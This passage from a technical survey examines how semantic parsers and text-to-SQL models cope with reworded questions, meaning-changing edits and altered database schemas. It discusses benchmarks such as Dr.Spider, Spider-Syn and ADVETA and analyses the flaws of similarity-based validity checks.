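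| Dataset | Meaning rating, original attack | Meaning rating, stricter attack | Success, original attack | Success, stricter attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The attack's success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points, mostly because of the limits on similarity. Removing only the grammar checker raised the success rate by less than 2 points on every dataset. Removing the limit on sentence similarity raised it to between 23% and 45%, and removing the limit on word similarity raised it to between 53% and 87%.

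Limits this strict probably also reject many good synonyms, so we can't conclude that nearly all the original successes were invalid. But the results show that an attack's success rate means little without evidence about how many of its edits kept the meaning.

### How an edit can fool a similarity score

Like Huang and colleagues' Sentence-BERT step, these limits depend on a model's judgement of similarity. The model S turns each sentence into a vector, and an edit passes if the cosine of the angle between the two vectors is high enough:

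S(x, x̂) ≥ ε

Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, points out that the similarity model S can make mistakes too. In one example, the sentence "Two men are sitting down" follows from a sentence about two bearded men who sit side by side. An edit changes it to "Two women are standing down", and the classifier correctly labels the new pair a contradiction. But S, here the Universal Sentence Encoder, scores the edit at 0.93, and published attacks have accepted anything above 0.8 or even 0.5. The attack therefore counts this as a classifier error, although S made the mistake. Morris calls an edit that S wrongly accepts a second-order adversarial example. In a first-order adversarial example, S rightly accepts the edit and the classifier misclassifies the result.

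A simplified encoder shows why a score can stay high after the meaning has changed. Suppose that it adds up the vectors of a sentence's n words, that all of them have length 1, and that different words' vectors are at right angles. If someone replaces one word with another whose vector has cosine ρ with the old one, the similarity of the two sentences is

(n − 1 + ρ) / n

In a twelve-word question, replacing one word with an unrelated one (ρ = 0) still leaves a similarity of 0.92. Replacing a word with an opposite that has a similar vector, say ρ = 0.7, leaves 0.975. Real encoders also take word order and context into account, but Morris notes that a single replacement affects their scores less as the text gets longer, too.

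*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports that SONAR, a recent encoder, gives a similarity of 0.96 to two long sentences about grants that differ only in whether funding "may be available" or "may very well be available". Negating one of them raises the similarity to 0.98. Numbers are also a problem. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) tested 24 models and found that for 19 of them, the similarity of two numbers depended more on how they looked as text than on how close they were in size. An embedding similarity score could easily miss the difference between "1980" and "1890", which requires a different query.

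To find out how common second-order examples are, Morris attacked two similarity models directly. The attack replaced at least three words with antonyms, used a language model to keep the result plausible, and succeeded if the similarity score stayed above ε. At any given threshold, an ordinary synonym attack on classifiers found first-order examples more than twice as often as this attack found second-order ones. That is only mildly reassuring for semantic parsing, because the attack had to change at least three words, while changing one is enough to change a query. The comparison also does not measure what share of an ordinary attack's successes are second-order.

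The same models did poorly on PAWS, a collection of sentence pairs that share most of their words but may differ in meaning. Swapping the two cities in a flight request produces such a pair. The Universal Sentence Encoder scored a true paraphrase above a false one 61% of the time and BERTScore 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Language models as judges of meaning

Tran used a large language model, Llama-3.3-70B, to judge whether the toolkit's edits had kept the meaning in 313 pairs of original and edited texts. Layout changes, such as extra spaces, passed every time, but word-level edits passed only 74% of the time. The average pass rate for all the edits that Tran classes as natural and meaning-preserving was 67%. Edits that deliberately changed the content passed 15% of the time, so the model was not approving everything.

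A high pass rate also means little if an edit hardly changes the text, so Tran measured how many characters changed. Cosine similarity would have been a poor second check because it tended to correlate with the judge's verdicts.

These figures come from only six original texts, and Tran presents them as a demonstration, not as reliable rates for each edit. The judge could also be lenient, accepting a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that began "Why did the capital of France". A parser's test set needs a stricter judge, or at least one that is given the schema and the gold query, as Dr.Spider's reviewers were.

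### How faulty rewordings inflate a measured loss

The effect of faulty rewordings on a parser's score is easy to calculate. Let a be the parser's accuracy on the rewordings that kept the meaning, and let e be the share that did not. If the scorer marks every answer to a faulty rewording wrong, the measured accuracy m is

m = a(1 − e)

A parser with a true accuracy of 77% therefore appears to score 65.5% if 15% of the rewordings are faulty. If s is its accuracy on the original questions, the measured loss is

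s − m = (s − a) + ae

The first part is the real loss and the second comes from the faulty rewordings. If the parser got 87% of the originals right and its real loss is 10 points, the measured loss is 21.5 points. Even a parser that loses nothing from rewording would appear to drop from 87% to 74%.

In practice, a parser can also gain points on faulty rewordings. If it misses the change and repeats the old logical form, the scorer marks it right. Let r be the share of faulty rewordings on which this happens. Then

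m = a(1 − e) + re

This favors parsers that miss changes in meaning. With e = 0.15, a parser with a = 0.80 that detects every change (r = 0) scores 68%, while a worse parser with a = 0.75 that misses 60% of the changes (r = 0.6) scores about 73%. Faulty rewordings can therefore reverse the ranking of two parsers as well as lower their scores. If r is unknown, a measured accuracy of 65.5% with e = 0.15 could mean a true accuracy anywhere from 59% to 77%.

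The simpler formula gives a rough test of Huang and colleagues' decision not to check function-word edits. On ATIS, replacing function words lowered Coarse2Fine's accuracy from 86.1% to 68.2%, the plain encoder-decoder's from 70.9% to 59.2%, and TranX's from 76.7% to 67.7%. For faulty edits to explain each loss in full, e, the share of edits that are faulty, would have to be 21%, 17% and 12% respectively. But e has a single value, because all three parsers were tested on the same edited questions. At 12%, faulty edits would account for all of TranX's loss and about half of Coarse2Fine's. A higher value is possible only if TranX was marked correct on some faulty edits because it missed the change in meaning, or if it did better on valid rewordings than on the originals. On GeoQuery, where fewer questions depend on a preposition, the same calculation gives values of only 5% to 8%.

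## When the output should change: altered questions and altered databases

### A parser that always gives the same query

A parser that answers every question with the query for the capital of Texas is useless, even though rewording a question never changes the parser's output. Ma and Wang's MT-TEQL only compares outputs, so it would find no errors in this parser.

This parser does not count as robust under the definition of an adversarial example, because the definition compares its output with the gold logical form y. Suppose there are 100 questions with one rewording each, and two of the questions ask for the capital of Texas. The parser gets 2 of the 100 rewordings right, so its perturbation accuracy is 2%, and the other 98 rewordings are adversarial examples. Its robust accuracy is still 100%, because it got only those two original questions right and it also gets their rewordings right.

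A less crude parser can also satisfy the correctness condition. Suppose every training question about population density asks for the highest value, and the parser has learned to output `argmax` whenever a question contains "density". If the test questions have the same bias, the parser can be correct on all of them and on every rewording. It would still return the state with the largest density when asked for the one with the smallest. No meaning-preserving perturbation can expose this fault, since the condition o(x̂) = y excludes every question whose correct form contains `argmin`.

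A bigger test set could expose it, because the "smallest" question would then be one of the original questions. If a dataset covered every meaning and B(x) covered every phrasing, a parser that was correct on all the perturbations would be correct on every question. Real datasets miss some meanings, and editing a question so that its meaning changes is an easy way to test a parser on them.

### Over-sensitivity and over-stability

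Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, distinguish two faults. An over-sensitive model changes its output after an edit that keeps the meaning. An over-stable model keeps its output after an edit that changes the meaning. For a parser that got the original question right, the possibilities are:

| | Output stays the same | Output changes |
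|---|---|---|
| The old query is still correct | right | wrong: over-sensitive |
| A new query is correct | wrong: over-stable | right only if the output is the new query |

One of the systems they tested, VHRED, replies to requests for help with the Ubuntu operating system. They scored each reply by its overlap with the technical verbs and nouns in a human's reply. Some of their edits negated the main verb of a message or replaced words with their opposites, such as "install" with "uninstall". The human's reply to the original message is then no longer appropriate, so a system that responds to the edit should score lower against it.

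| Edit to the message | F1, technical verbs | F1, technical nouns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.94 | 3.52 |
| Paraphrase by a neural model | 4.25 | 2.48 |
| Negation | 6.06 | 3.42 |
| Antonyms | 5.85 | 3.56 |

Paraphrasing cut both scores by more than a quarter, while negation and antonyms made no statistically significant difference. VHRED therefore seems to have been too sensitive to changes in wording and not sensitive enough to changes in meaning. Its scores were low on the 100-point scale even before the edits, though, so its replies already had little in common with the human ones.

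Two copies of another system, DynoNet, play a game in which each holds a private list and they must find the entry they share. None of the edits that worked on VHRED hurt DynoNet. Niu and Bansal found that it ignored everything in a message except entity names, so its apparent robustness was a form of over-stability.

They also trained VHRED to notice the edits. Let s be the original message, a the edited one and t the old reply. The training adds a penalty

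max(0, M + log P(t | a) − log P(t | s))

With M = 0.1, the penalty disappears only when the edit makes the old reply about 10% less probable. Training on negated messages lowered the verb score on such messages from 6.06 to 5.01, as intended, while the score on ordinary messages stayed at 6.07. This remedy is too weak for a parser because it discourages the old output without supplying the correct one. A parser could avoid the penalty by answering the "smallest" question with any other wrong query.

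### Contrast sets

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) also require the new answer to be correct. A contrast set is a group of inputs x′ close to a test input x, each with a correct label y′ that usually differs from x's label y. A model is consistent on the set only if it gets every input right, including x. A parser that always gives the same output therefore fails any set that contains two different labels.

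Gardner and colleagues describe adversarial examples as "almost the methodological opposite" of contrast sets, because an adversarial edit leaves the correct label unchanged. They wrote the edits for their contrast sets without looking at any model's mistakes. Edits chosen to defeat one model would reveal more about that model's quirks than about the task.

"Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" presents contrast sets for ten datasets. In DROP, a collection of questions about paragraphs, the edits included changing "shortest" to "longest" and "How many countries" to "Which countries". Similar edits to a question about a database would require a new query. A leading model's F1 score fell from 79.9 on the original questions to 54.2 on the edited ones, and it got every question right in only 39% of the sets.

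Their test of grammatical parsers is even closer to semantic parsing. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase "with local US commanders" belongs to "talks". If the sentence ends "with great urgency" instead, that phrase belongs to "demanded". A parser that scores 95.7% on a standard test got both versions right in 17.3% of pairs. Guessing at random between the two attachments would get both right in 25% of pairs, so the parser must often have chosen the same attachment for both sentences.

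The edited examples might have been harder than the originals, so Gardner and colleagues took the tests themselves on four of the datasets, each answering only examples that someone else had written. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, while the models' scores on the same datasets fell by 4.6 to 15.2. The researchers acknowledge that a good result is less informative than a bad one, since a model that passes a contrast set may still fail on a nearby input that nobody wrote.

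### When robustness training hides real changes

Image classifiers can be over-stable too. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) used a network that can run backwards. They combined its class scores for one photograph with everything else it had computed for a second, then ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the first. They attribute this to the usual training objective, which rewards a network for using enough features to label the training images but not for using the rest.

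Training a classifier to resist small changes can make this fault worse. Tramèr and colleagues altered images of digits to turn them into other digits, changing each pixel by at most 0.4. An ordinary classifier agreed with people on 51% of the successfully altered images. Binary-ABS, a classifier designed to resist alterations, agreed on 8%, although it had scored 60% on the usual robustness test with the same limit.

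The conflict arises because the test measures distance pixel by pixel, and by that measure a 3 may be closer to some 5 than to another 3. If the limit ε is small, a model can pass the test and still misread the other 3. If ε is large enough to include the other 3, the model must also call the 5 a 3 to pass.

Huang and colleagues' definition avoids this conflict because S_perturb contains only utterances for which the old logical form is correct. An ideal parser keeps its output for all of them and changes it for every other utterance. The conflict returns when researchers replace the ideal parser o with a cruder test, such as a similarity score, or don't check the edits at all. Huang and colleagues took this risk when they used unchecked examples for extra training, since an edit that replaced "to" with "from" would teach the parser to ignore the direction of travel. They measured the effect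 of this training on ordinary questions and on rewordings, but not on edits that change the meaning, so their results can't show whether it made the parsers over-stable.

Extra training data can also help. Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted the training digits slightly, which never changes the correct label, and the resulting classifiers agreed with people more often. They still did worse than an undefended classifier. The equivalent for a parser would be to train on human-checked rewordings and on meaning-changing edits paired with their new logical forms.

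### Giving the edited question its own gold form

Huang and colleagues left meaning-changing edits out of their tests, calling adversarial examples of this kind "not well defined". Such edits are testable, though, once each edited utterance x′ has its own gold form y′. The test set is then

S_change(x, y) = { (x′, y′) : x′ ∈ B(x), o(x′) = y′ and y′ ≠ y }

and the parser fails on a pair if f(x′) ≠ y′. If it also repeats the old form, so that f(x′) = y, it is over-stable. This is as exact as the definition for rewordings, and it depends on the same ideal parser. The practical difference is the cost of writing the new forms.

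Chang and colleagues cut the cost by having a program edit the question and the query together. Dr.Spider has five tests of this kind:

| Test | Change to the question | Change to the query |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | "more than one" → "at least one" | `count(*) > 1` → `count(*) >= 1` |
| Sort order | "from the oldest to the youngest" → "from the youngest to the oldest" | `DESC` → `ASC` |
| Number not stored in the database | "3 youngest winners" → "5 youngest winners" | `LIMIT 3` → `LIMIT 5` |
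| Text stored in the database | "from France" → "from Netherlands" | `'France'` → `'Netherlands'` |
| Number stored in the database | "more than 150" → "more than 145" | `> 150` → `> 145` |

They kept the wording as close to the original as possible, so that any failure would be due to the change in meaning, not an unfamiliar phrase. The program uses "at least", which is common in Spider's training questions, instead of "no less than". It replaces "3rd" with "4th" and "three" with "four", but leaves 0 and 1 alone because questions often express them without a number.

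These are the execution accuracies, before and after the edits, for PICARD, the best parser they trained on Spider, and Codex, a language model that they prompted with examples:

| Test | Questions | PICARD | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 178 | 68.0 → 68.0 | 73.6 → 66.9 |
| Sort order | 192 | 79.2 → 74.5 | 57.8 → 57.8 |
| Number not in the database | 131 | 83.2 → 77.1 | 87.8 → 89.3 |
| Text in the database | 911 | 64.7 → 65.1 | 73.3 → 72.4 |
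| Number in the database | 410 | 86.3 → 85.1 | 80.5 → 79.3 |
| Average of the five tests | | 76.3 → 74.0 | 74.6 → 73.1 |

PICARD lost 2.3 points on average, far less than the 11 it lost on paraphrased questions. It did worst on numbers such as the 3 in "3 youngest winners". It parsed that phrase correctly, but for "8 youngest winners" it produced a query for winners whose age is 8. The parser changed its output but attached the number to the wrong part of the query, so this was not over-stability.

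An unchanged average can also hide errors. On the comparison test, PICARD got about 121 of the 178 questions right before the edits and about 121 right after them, but only about 108 were right both times. The accuracy of T5-base, a much smaller model from the same family, fell from 50.0% to 32.6% on this test.

Execution accuracy probably overstates the parsers' performance slightly, because a query that doesn't reflect a small edit can still return the right rows. In the comparison example, `HAVING count(*) >= 1` is true of every group, so a query without the condition would also pass. Still, these parsers adjusted to most one-phrase changes of meaning when the new phrase was familiar.

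### Same question, renamed or extended tables

A parser takes both the question and the schema as input, so its correct output can change even when the question stays the same. If someone renames the column `capital` to `seat_of_government`, the question "what is the capital of Texas" keeps its meaning, but the old query no longer runs. Other edits to a database should not change the correct query. MT-TEQL makes only edits of this kind, and Chang and colleagues note that they lower parsers' scores by just 2.5 points on average.

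In *Towards Robustness of Text-to-SQL Models Against Natural and Realistic Adversarial Table Perturbation*, Pi, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested two kinds of table change separately, keeping the questions the same. In one part of their test set, ADVETA, annotators renamed columns and updated the gold queries to match. In the other, annotators added columns related to the existing ones and left the gold queries unchanged.

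One question asks for the names and citizenships of the students with the top three scores. When the "Citizenship" column became "Nationality", a parser left it out of its query. When the table gained the columns "Instructor Name" and "Grade", the parser returned the instructors' names too and sorted the students by grade instead of score.

| Parser and dataset | Original tables | Columns renamed | Columns added |
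|---|---|---|---|
| DuoRAT, Spider | 69.9% | 23.8% | 36.4% |
| ETA, Spider | 70.8% | 27.6% | 39.9% |
| SQLova, WikiSQL | 81.6% | 27.2% | 66.2% |
| CESQL, WikiSQL | 84.3% | 52.2% | 71.2% |

Across all the parsers and datasets, renaming columns cut accuracy by an average of 53.1% of its original value, and adding columns cut it by 25.6%. Pi and colleagues required that SQL experts could still write the correct query after each edit. An added column could not substitute for an existing one, since the old query would then be only one of several correct answers. For example, adding a "profits" column beside "sales" tests the parser, but adding "revenue" might make the question ambiguous. A second annotator reviewed each edit.

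Chang and colleagues also renamed columns, but they changed only a sample of them at a time. They then went further and changed the form in which the database stores its facts. The accuracies before and after were:

| Edit to the database | Example | PICARD | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | `country` → `nation` | 73.0 → 56.5 | 68.9 → 62.0 |
| Abbreviation | `ranking-points` → `rank-pts` | 74.9 → 64.7 | 70.2 → 68.6 |
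| Equivalent content | `age` → `birthyear` | 88.7 → 43.7 | 78.8 → 51.6 |

Equivalent content is the hardest test because matching words is no longer enough. When a year-of-birth column replaces an age column, a query for the youngest singer needs the new column and the opposite sort order, since the youngest singer has the lowest age but the latest year of birth. PICARD kept `ORDER BY age` for this question, but it changed the column and sort order correctly for a question about the youngest pet. When a true-or-false column `is_dog` replaced the column for the type of pet, PICARD used the new column but compared it with the value `'D'`. Its errors therefore include both over-stability and failed attempts to adapt.

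Codex was less accurate than PICARD on the original databases but more accurate after every kind of edit. Chang and colleagues suggest that the public code used to train Codex contained many abbreviated column names.

### Added, split and missing tables

In *EvoSchema*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) applied ten kinds of edit to BIRD's schemas, including splitting and merging tables. Two of the ten remove a column or table that the question needs. The correct output is then a statement that the database has too little information, so a parser that must always produce a query will get these cases wrong.

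One of their results shows how a gap in the training data can look like a lack of robustness. They fine-tuned Code Llama on questions that each came with only the relevant tables. When they tested it the same way, its F1 score for choosing tables was 89.8, but the score fell to 57.9 when they added irrelevant tables. The model had probably learned that every table in the prompt belongs in the query. GPT-4, which they did not fine-tune, fell only from 89.0 to 85.8. After training on varied schemas, Code Llama scored 89.5 with the irrelevant tables present.

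Writing new gold queries for the harder edits took a lot of work. GPT-4 wrote them for the split and merged tables, and around 30% of its output was low quality. People spent about 175 hours checking the test examples.

### The same facts in ten schemas

Kanchinadam, Menachery and Deshpande (2026), in *Same Data, Different Schemas*, compare answers so that they don't have to write gold queries. They began with a plan of a social-media service that lists its kinds of account and content and how they are related. From it they built ten databases that hold the same facts. For example, one database keeps all accounts in a single table with a column for account type, while another has separate tables for creators, streamers and subscribers. A correct parser has to write different queries for the two, but they should return the same result. Invariance is still the right target, as long as it applies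 to the denotation and not to the logical form.

They gave four language models the same 15 questions on each of the ten schemas. For each question, they compared the results across all 45 pairs of schemas and counted how often the two results in a pair matched. They then repeated the test with a retail database, clearer questions and some newer models.

| Model family | Agreement, social media | Agreement, retail |
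|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 81.6% | 88.7% |
| Claude | 67.8% | 82.2% |
| GPT | 43.6% | 69.3% |
| DeepSeek | 33.9% | 47.4% |

Adding the original plan and a description of the schema to the retail prompts helped every model, but about 10% of the pairs still disagreed.

Some mismatches are plain errors. A question about views of each creator's content should have covered 2,843 creators, but on a schema with no separate creators table, one query used the streamers table, which includes only some of the creators, and returned 1,480 rows. Another mismatch is less clear. Asked how many clips came from each live stream, Claude wrote one query that listed streams with no clips as zero and another that left them out. The words "each live stream" favour the first result, but many users would accept either.

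Low agreement limits how accurate a model can be, although high agreement does not guarantee accuracy, as the constant parser shows. Suppose each question has one correct result. If a model is right on k of the ten schemas, those k results all match, so at least k(k − 1)/2 of the 45 pairs agree. DeepSeek's 33.9% agreement on the social-media questions is about 15 pairs, so k averages at most about 6 and its accuracy was at most about 60%. The same calculation gives Gemini a ceiling of about 91%.

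The schemas may not explain all the disagreement. Kanchinadam and colleagues report that DeepSeek wrote different queries for the same question on two schemas whose relevant tables had the same structure, and only one of the queries was correct. The study also collected only one query for each question on each schema, so it does not measure how often a model's queries for the same question would have disagreed on an unchanged database.

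## Tests on trained parsers, 2018 to 2023

Between 2018 and 2023, researchers tested several kinds of neural parser on reworded questions. Newer models have replaced all of these parsers, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

### Letter swaps and back-translation on ATIS

Xu and colleagues published such a test in 2018, three years before Huang and colleagues described theirs as the first. Xu and colleagues' parser turns a question into a graph with a node for each word. Some links follow the word order, and others record grammatical relations, such as which noun is the subject of a verb. Extra nodes stand for whole phrases, such as "not related with AI". Over ten rounds, the parser updates each node's vector with information from neighbouring nodes, and a decoder then writes the logical form. Xu and colleagues trained versions with different parts of the graph to see whether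 grammatical information made the parser more robust.

Their first edit swapped two letters in up to five words of an ATIS question, as in "nosie" for "noise". They did not change any word that corresponds to part of the logical form, so the correct output stayed the same. Every version of the parser became less accurate as the number of misspelled words grew, and the version that used only word order lost the most accuracy.

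The second edit was back-translation through a language such as Chinese. Xu and colleagues read the results and judged that 94% had kept their meaning.

| Information in the graph | Original questions | Back-translated | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word order only | 84.8% | 78.7% | 6.1 |
| Phrases only | 82.9% | 77.3% | 5.6 |
| Grammatical relations only | 83.5% | 80.1% | 3.4 |
| Word order and relations | 85.2% | 82.3% | 2.9 |
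| All three | 86.0% | 83.5% | 2.5 |

Grammatical relations helped most, perhaps because the link between a verb and its object can survive a change in word order. The faulty 6% of translations amount to about 30 questions, and the full parser's loss of 2.5 points amounts to only about 12, so it may have lost nothing on the valid rewordings. Faulty translations are less likely to explain the differences between versions, since every version received the same questions.

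### Three parsers, three datasets and six edits

Huang and colleagues tested more parsers on more data, training a plain encoder-decoder, Coarse2Fine and TranX on the original training questions of Jobs, GeoQuery and ATIS. They compared each parser's exact-match accuracy on the test questions before and after the six kinds of edit. On GeoQuery, the accuracy of Coarse2Fine, the most accurate of the three parsers there, fell from 87.2% to 78.0%.

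| Dataset | Parser | Before | After | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Encoder-decoder | 86.2% | 76.1% | 87.8% |
| Jobs | Coarse2Fine | 83.6% | 72.4% | 86.0% |
| Jobs | TranX | 82.7% | 78.8% | 92.2% |
| GeoQuery | Encoder-decoder | 85.5% | 72.6% | 83.1% |
| GeoQuery | Coarse2Fine | 87.2% | 78.0% | 89.1% |
| GeoQuery | TranX | 86.0% | 72.4% | 85.1% |
| ATIS | Encoder-decoder | 70.7% | 60.6% | 81.3% |
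| ATIS | Coarse2Fine | 85.1% | 71.8% | 82.3% |
| ATIS | TranX | 78.5% | 64.9% | 83.1% |

No parser was the most robust on every dataset. On Jobs, TranX had the lowest accuracy before the edits and the highest after them. On ATIS, Coarse2Fine answered the most reworded questions correctly because it had answered more of the original questions correctly. All three parsers kept about the same share of their originally correct answers.

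These overall figures give every edited question equal weight, and most of the edits changed only single words. Splitting Coarse2Fine's results by kind of edit shows much larger losses when the whole sentence changed:

| Edit | GeoQuery | ATIS | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a function word | 87.6 → 85.2 | 84.2 → 82.7 | 84.4 → 77.8 |
| Delete a function word | 85.7 → 72.6 | 83.1 → 73.2 | 84.2 → 81.5 |
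| Replace function words | 87.0 → 82.3 | 86.1 → 68.2 | 84.2 → 71.6 |
| Replace another word | 87.4 → 70.9 | 85.6 → 68.9 | 79.1 → 76.9 |
| Back-translate | 86.9 → 56.3 | 86.6 → 63.3 | 84.4 → 46.1 |
| Reorder | 90.8 → 48.9 | 87.0 → 52.1 | 84.9 → 48.8 |

The GeoQuery percentages for reordering are consistent with a set of 141 questions, of which Coarse2Fine got 128 right before the edit and 69 after it. It lost 59 correct answers and gained none. If about 6% of the reorderings that passed the crowd workers' vote were faulty, as estimated earlier, they could account for only eight or nine of these losses.

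Coarse2Fine's reported accuracy of 72.6% on GeoQuery after deletion is probably a mistake. Huang and colleagues also report a robust accuracy of 93.7% on these questions, meaning that the parser kept 93.7% of its originally correct answers. It got 85.7% of the original questions right, so it must have scored at least 80.3% after the edit. The same two accuracies, 85.7% and 72.6%, appear for TranX, so someone may have copied them into the wrong column.

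The three parsers lost 20 to 23 points on ATIS after back-translation, while those that Xu and colleagues tested lost only 2.5 to 6.1. The parsers differed, but a version of Xu and colleagues' parser that used only word order is close in design to a plain encoder-decoder, so the rewordings probably account for much of the gap. Both teams used Google's translation service, but Huang and colleagues translated through Russian, French and Japanese, which may have changed the wording more. Neither team reports how much the new sentences differed from the originals, so their losses are hard to compare.

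The three parsers shared more than half of their adversarial examples on ATIS, but less than a quarter on Jobs. A shared failure may come from a gap in the training data, which was the same for all three, or from a faulty rewording.

### Why "what are" changed the answer

Some of the edits changed words that should make no difference. When Huang and colleagues changed "what is the capital of the state with the largest population density" to "what are the capital...", all three parsers failed to match the gold form. Coarse2Fine wrote

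```
(argmax $0 (state:t $0) (density:i $0))
```

This output returns New Jersey instead of Trenton on the three-state toy table because the parser dropped the request for a capital. TranX produced a lambda expression that still returns Trenton but fails exact match, and the encoder-decoder produced almost the same expression with a stray `density:i` at the end.

Huang and colleagues attribute such errors to overfitting, in which the parser learns to connect an unimportant word with part of the logical form. "Are" could easily become such a word. The gold form for "what are the major river in ohio" is a lambda expression that collects every matching river. A parser that has seen many such pairs among GeoQuery's 600 training questions may start a lambda expression whenever it reads "what are", even if only one answer is possible. Two of the three outputs fit this explanation. Changing "are"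 to "is" in questions that ask for a list would test it directly, by showing whether the parsers stop collecting all the answers.

Exact match also exaggerated some failures. For the back-translated question "what kind of work do you have with sql", the gold form selects jobs whose language is SQL. The encoder-decoder produced a form that selects jobs whose *application* is SQL, which is a real error. Coarse2Fine and TranX produced the correct language condition twice. Repeating a condition does not change the result, but the paper counts both outputs as adversarial examples.

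### Noise on word vectors and reworded training data

Huang and colleagues then tried three ways of training the parsers to resist rewording. Two of them disturb the word vectors that the parser computes from the question. Let v be these vectors, y the gold logical form and L the parser's loss. The gradient g = ∇L(v, y) points in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The fast gradient method (FGM) takes one step of size ε in that direction:

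v′ = v + ε × g / ‖g‖

The parser then trains on v′ with the original logical form y. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Both methods rely on an assumption taken from work on adversarial images, that the correct output stays the same for every input close to the original.

The third method adds reworded questions to the training data. Huang and colleagues picked 20% of the training questions at random and applied the six kinds of edit to them, without human checks.

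For Coarse2Fine, the reworded questions improved perturbation accuracy, robust accuracy and the attack success rate on every dataset. Adding noise to the word vectors hardly improved perturbation accuracy except on Jobs. Jia and Liang's 2016 method, which creates extra training data by joining two random training examples into one, produced no significant gain in standard or robust accuracy.

These results suggest that being close in vector space is a poor stand-in for having the same meaning. Reordering a question keeps nearly the same words but puts a different word at most positions, so the vector at each position may change completely. Small noise around the original vectors never produces such an input. Most points within range of the noise also don't correspond to any word, so the parser trains on inputs that no user could type. The evidence is not decisive, because Huang and colleagues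 do not give the size of the noise, ε, and another value might have worked better. The reworded training questions also had an advantage because they came from the same six programs as the test questions, and they may help less with other kinds of rewording.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the extra questions did not hurt accuracy on ordinary ones. This holds for Coarse2Fine on GeoQuery, where it scored 86.8% without them and 86.7% with all six kinds. On ATIS, its accuracy fell from 86.2% to 80.2% with all six kinds, and to 62.6% when the added questions had only nouns, verbs and adjectives replaced. The larger drop amounts to about 106 of the 448 test questions, far too many to be due to chance. TranX rose from 79.9% to 85.6% with the same kind of extra data, so the 62.6% figure could be a misprint or the result of a failed training run. Huang and colleagues found no significant change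 with t-tests, but they describe these as tests of whether accuracy had improved, which would not rule out a decline.

### Spider-Syn and matching words

The older datasets could not show what happens when a user's words differ from the names in an unfamiliar database. Gan and colleagues suspected that parsers trained on Spider relied on the two being identical. They tested this with Spider-Syn, where a question about "countries" might ask about "nations" instead. The exact-match accuracies were:

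| Parser | Spider | Spider-Syn |
|---|---|---|
| GNN | 48.5% | 23.6% |
| IRNet | 53.2% | 28.4% |
| RAT-SQL | 62.7% | 33.6% |
| RAT-SQL with BERT | 69.7% | 48.2% |

BERT, a language model pretrained on a large amount of text, helped RAT-SQL, but the parser still lost 21.5 points. Most of its errors were in the parts of the query that name columns. The F1 score for the `SELECT` clause, which lists the columns to return, fell from 0.910 to 0.699, while the score for choosing SQL keywords fell only from 0.897 to 0.876.

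All of these parsers had a built-in feature that records how much of each table or column name is matched by each word in the question. "Singers" gets 1 for a table called `singer`, 1/3 for `singer in concert` and 0 for `concert`. A synonym gets 0 for the correct name, just as an unrelated word would.

Gan, Chen and Purver (2023), in *Re-appraising the Schema Linking for Text-to-SQL*, tested the explanation by removing this feature. The accuracy of RAT-SQL with BERT rose from 48.2% to 52.7% on Spider-Syn and fell only from 69.7% to 69.3% on the ordinary questions. But the gap between the two tests shrank only from 21.5 points to 16.6, so most of the loss had another cause. BERT may itself rely on exact word matches, or it may fail to link different words that refer to the same column.

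Removing the feature lowered RAT-SQL's accuracy on Spider more without BERT, from 62.7% to 51.9%, although accuracy on Spider-Syn still improved. Gan, Chen and Purver argue that the parser needed the feature because it used three separate encoders for questions, tables and columns, so the same word could start with unrelated vectors. With one shared encoder, removing the feature lowered accuracy on Spider by only 3.8 points.

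They also put typos into the table and column names. Adding one letter to the end of every word longer than five letters cut the accuracy of RAT-SQL with BERT to 54.8%, but the version without the matching feature still scored 66.2%. Inserting the letter earlier in the word reduced the accuracy of both versions to about 31%. BERT splits unfamiliar words into pieces, and it can often recover a word that has only an extra letter at the end.

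### Remedies for synonyms

In the 2021 study, Gan and colleagues tried two kinds of remedy on RAT-SQL with BERT. The first trained the parser on questions with synonyms. The second left the trained parser unchanged and gave every table and column several names. If the question contained one of the extra names, such as "nation" for the table `country`, that name replaced the official one in the parser's input.

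They also attacked the parser with automatic replacements from GloVe and BERT-Attack. GloVe is a collection of word vectors in which each word has a single vector regardless of context. BERT-Attack is a program that suggests a word based on the whole question and other questions about the same database.

| Remedy | Spider | Spider-Syn | GloVe attack | BERT attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7% | 48.2% | 38.0% | 48.8% |
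| Train on Spider-Syn | 67.8% | 59.9% | 49.6% | 54.9% |
| Train on BERT-Attack replacements | 68.7% | 58.5% | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| Train on GloVe replacements | 48.7% | 27.7% | 29.7% | 33.8% |
| Extra names chosen by people | 67.4% | 62.6% | 34.2% | 44.5% |
| Extra names from GloVe | 68.7% | 56.0% | 61.2% | 52.5% |

The extra names chosen by people worked best on Spider-Syn because they were the same synonyms the test used. Against the two automatic attacks, these names gave worse results than no remedy. A company could write such a list for its own database, but the table shows that the list's value depends heavily on guessing users' words correctly.

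Training on GloVe replacements made the parser much worse, even against the GloVe attack. Closeness in vector space was again a bad guide to meaning. For "Which courses are taught on days MTW?", the nearest vectors gave "trajectory" for "courses" and the French word "jour" for "days". In BERT's vectors, the schema name closest to "trajectory" was then one for grade conversion instead of the one for courses. Gan and colleagues suggest that some of these training questions rewarded the parser for choosing the most similar name and others penalised that choice, so it learned neither to choose that name nor to avoid it.

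### Dr.Spider's nine question tests

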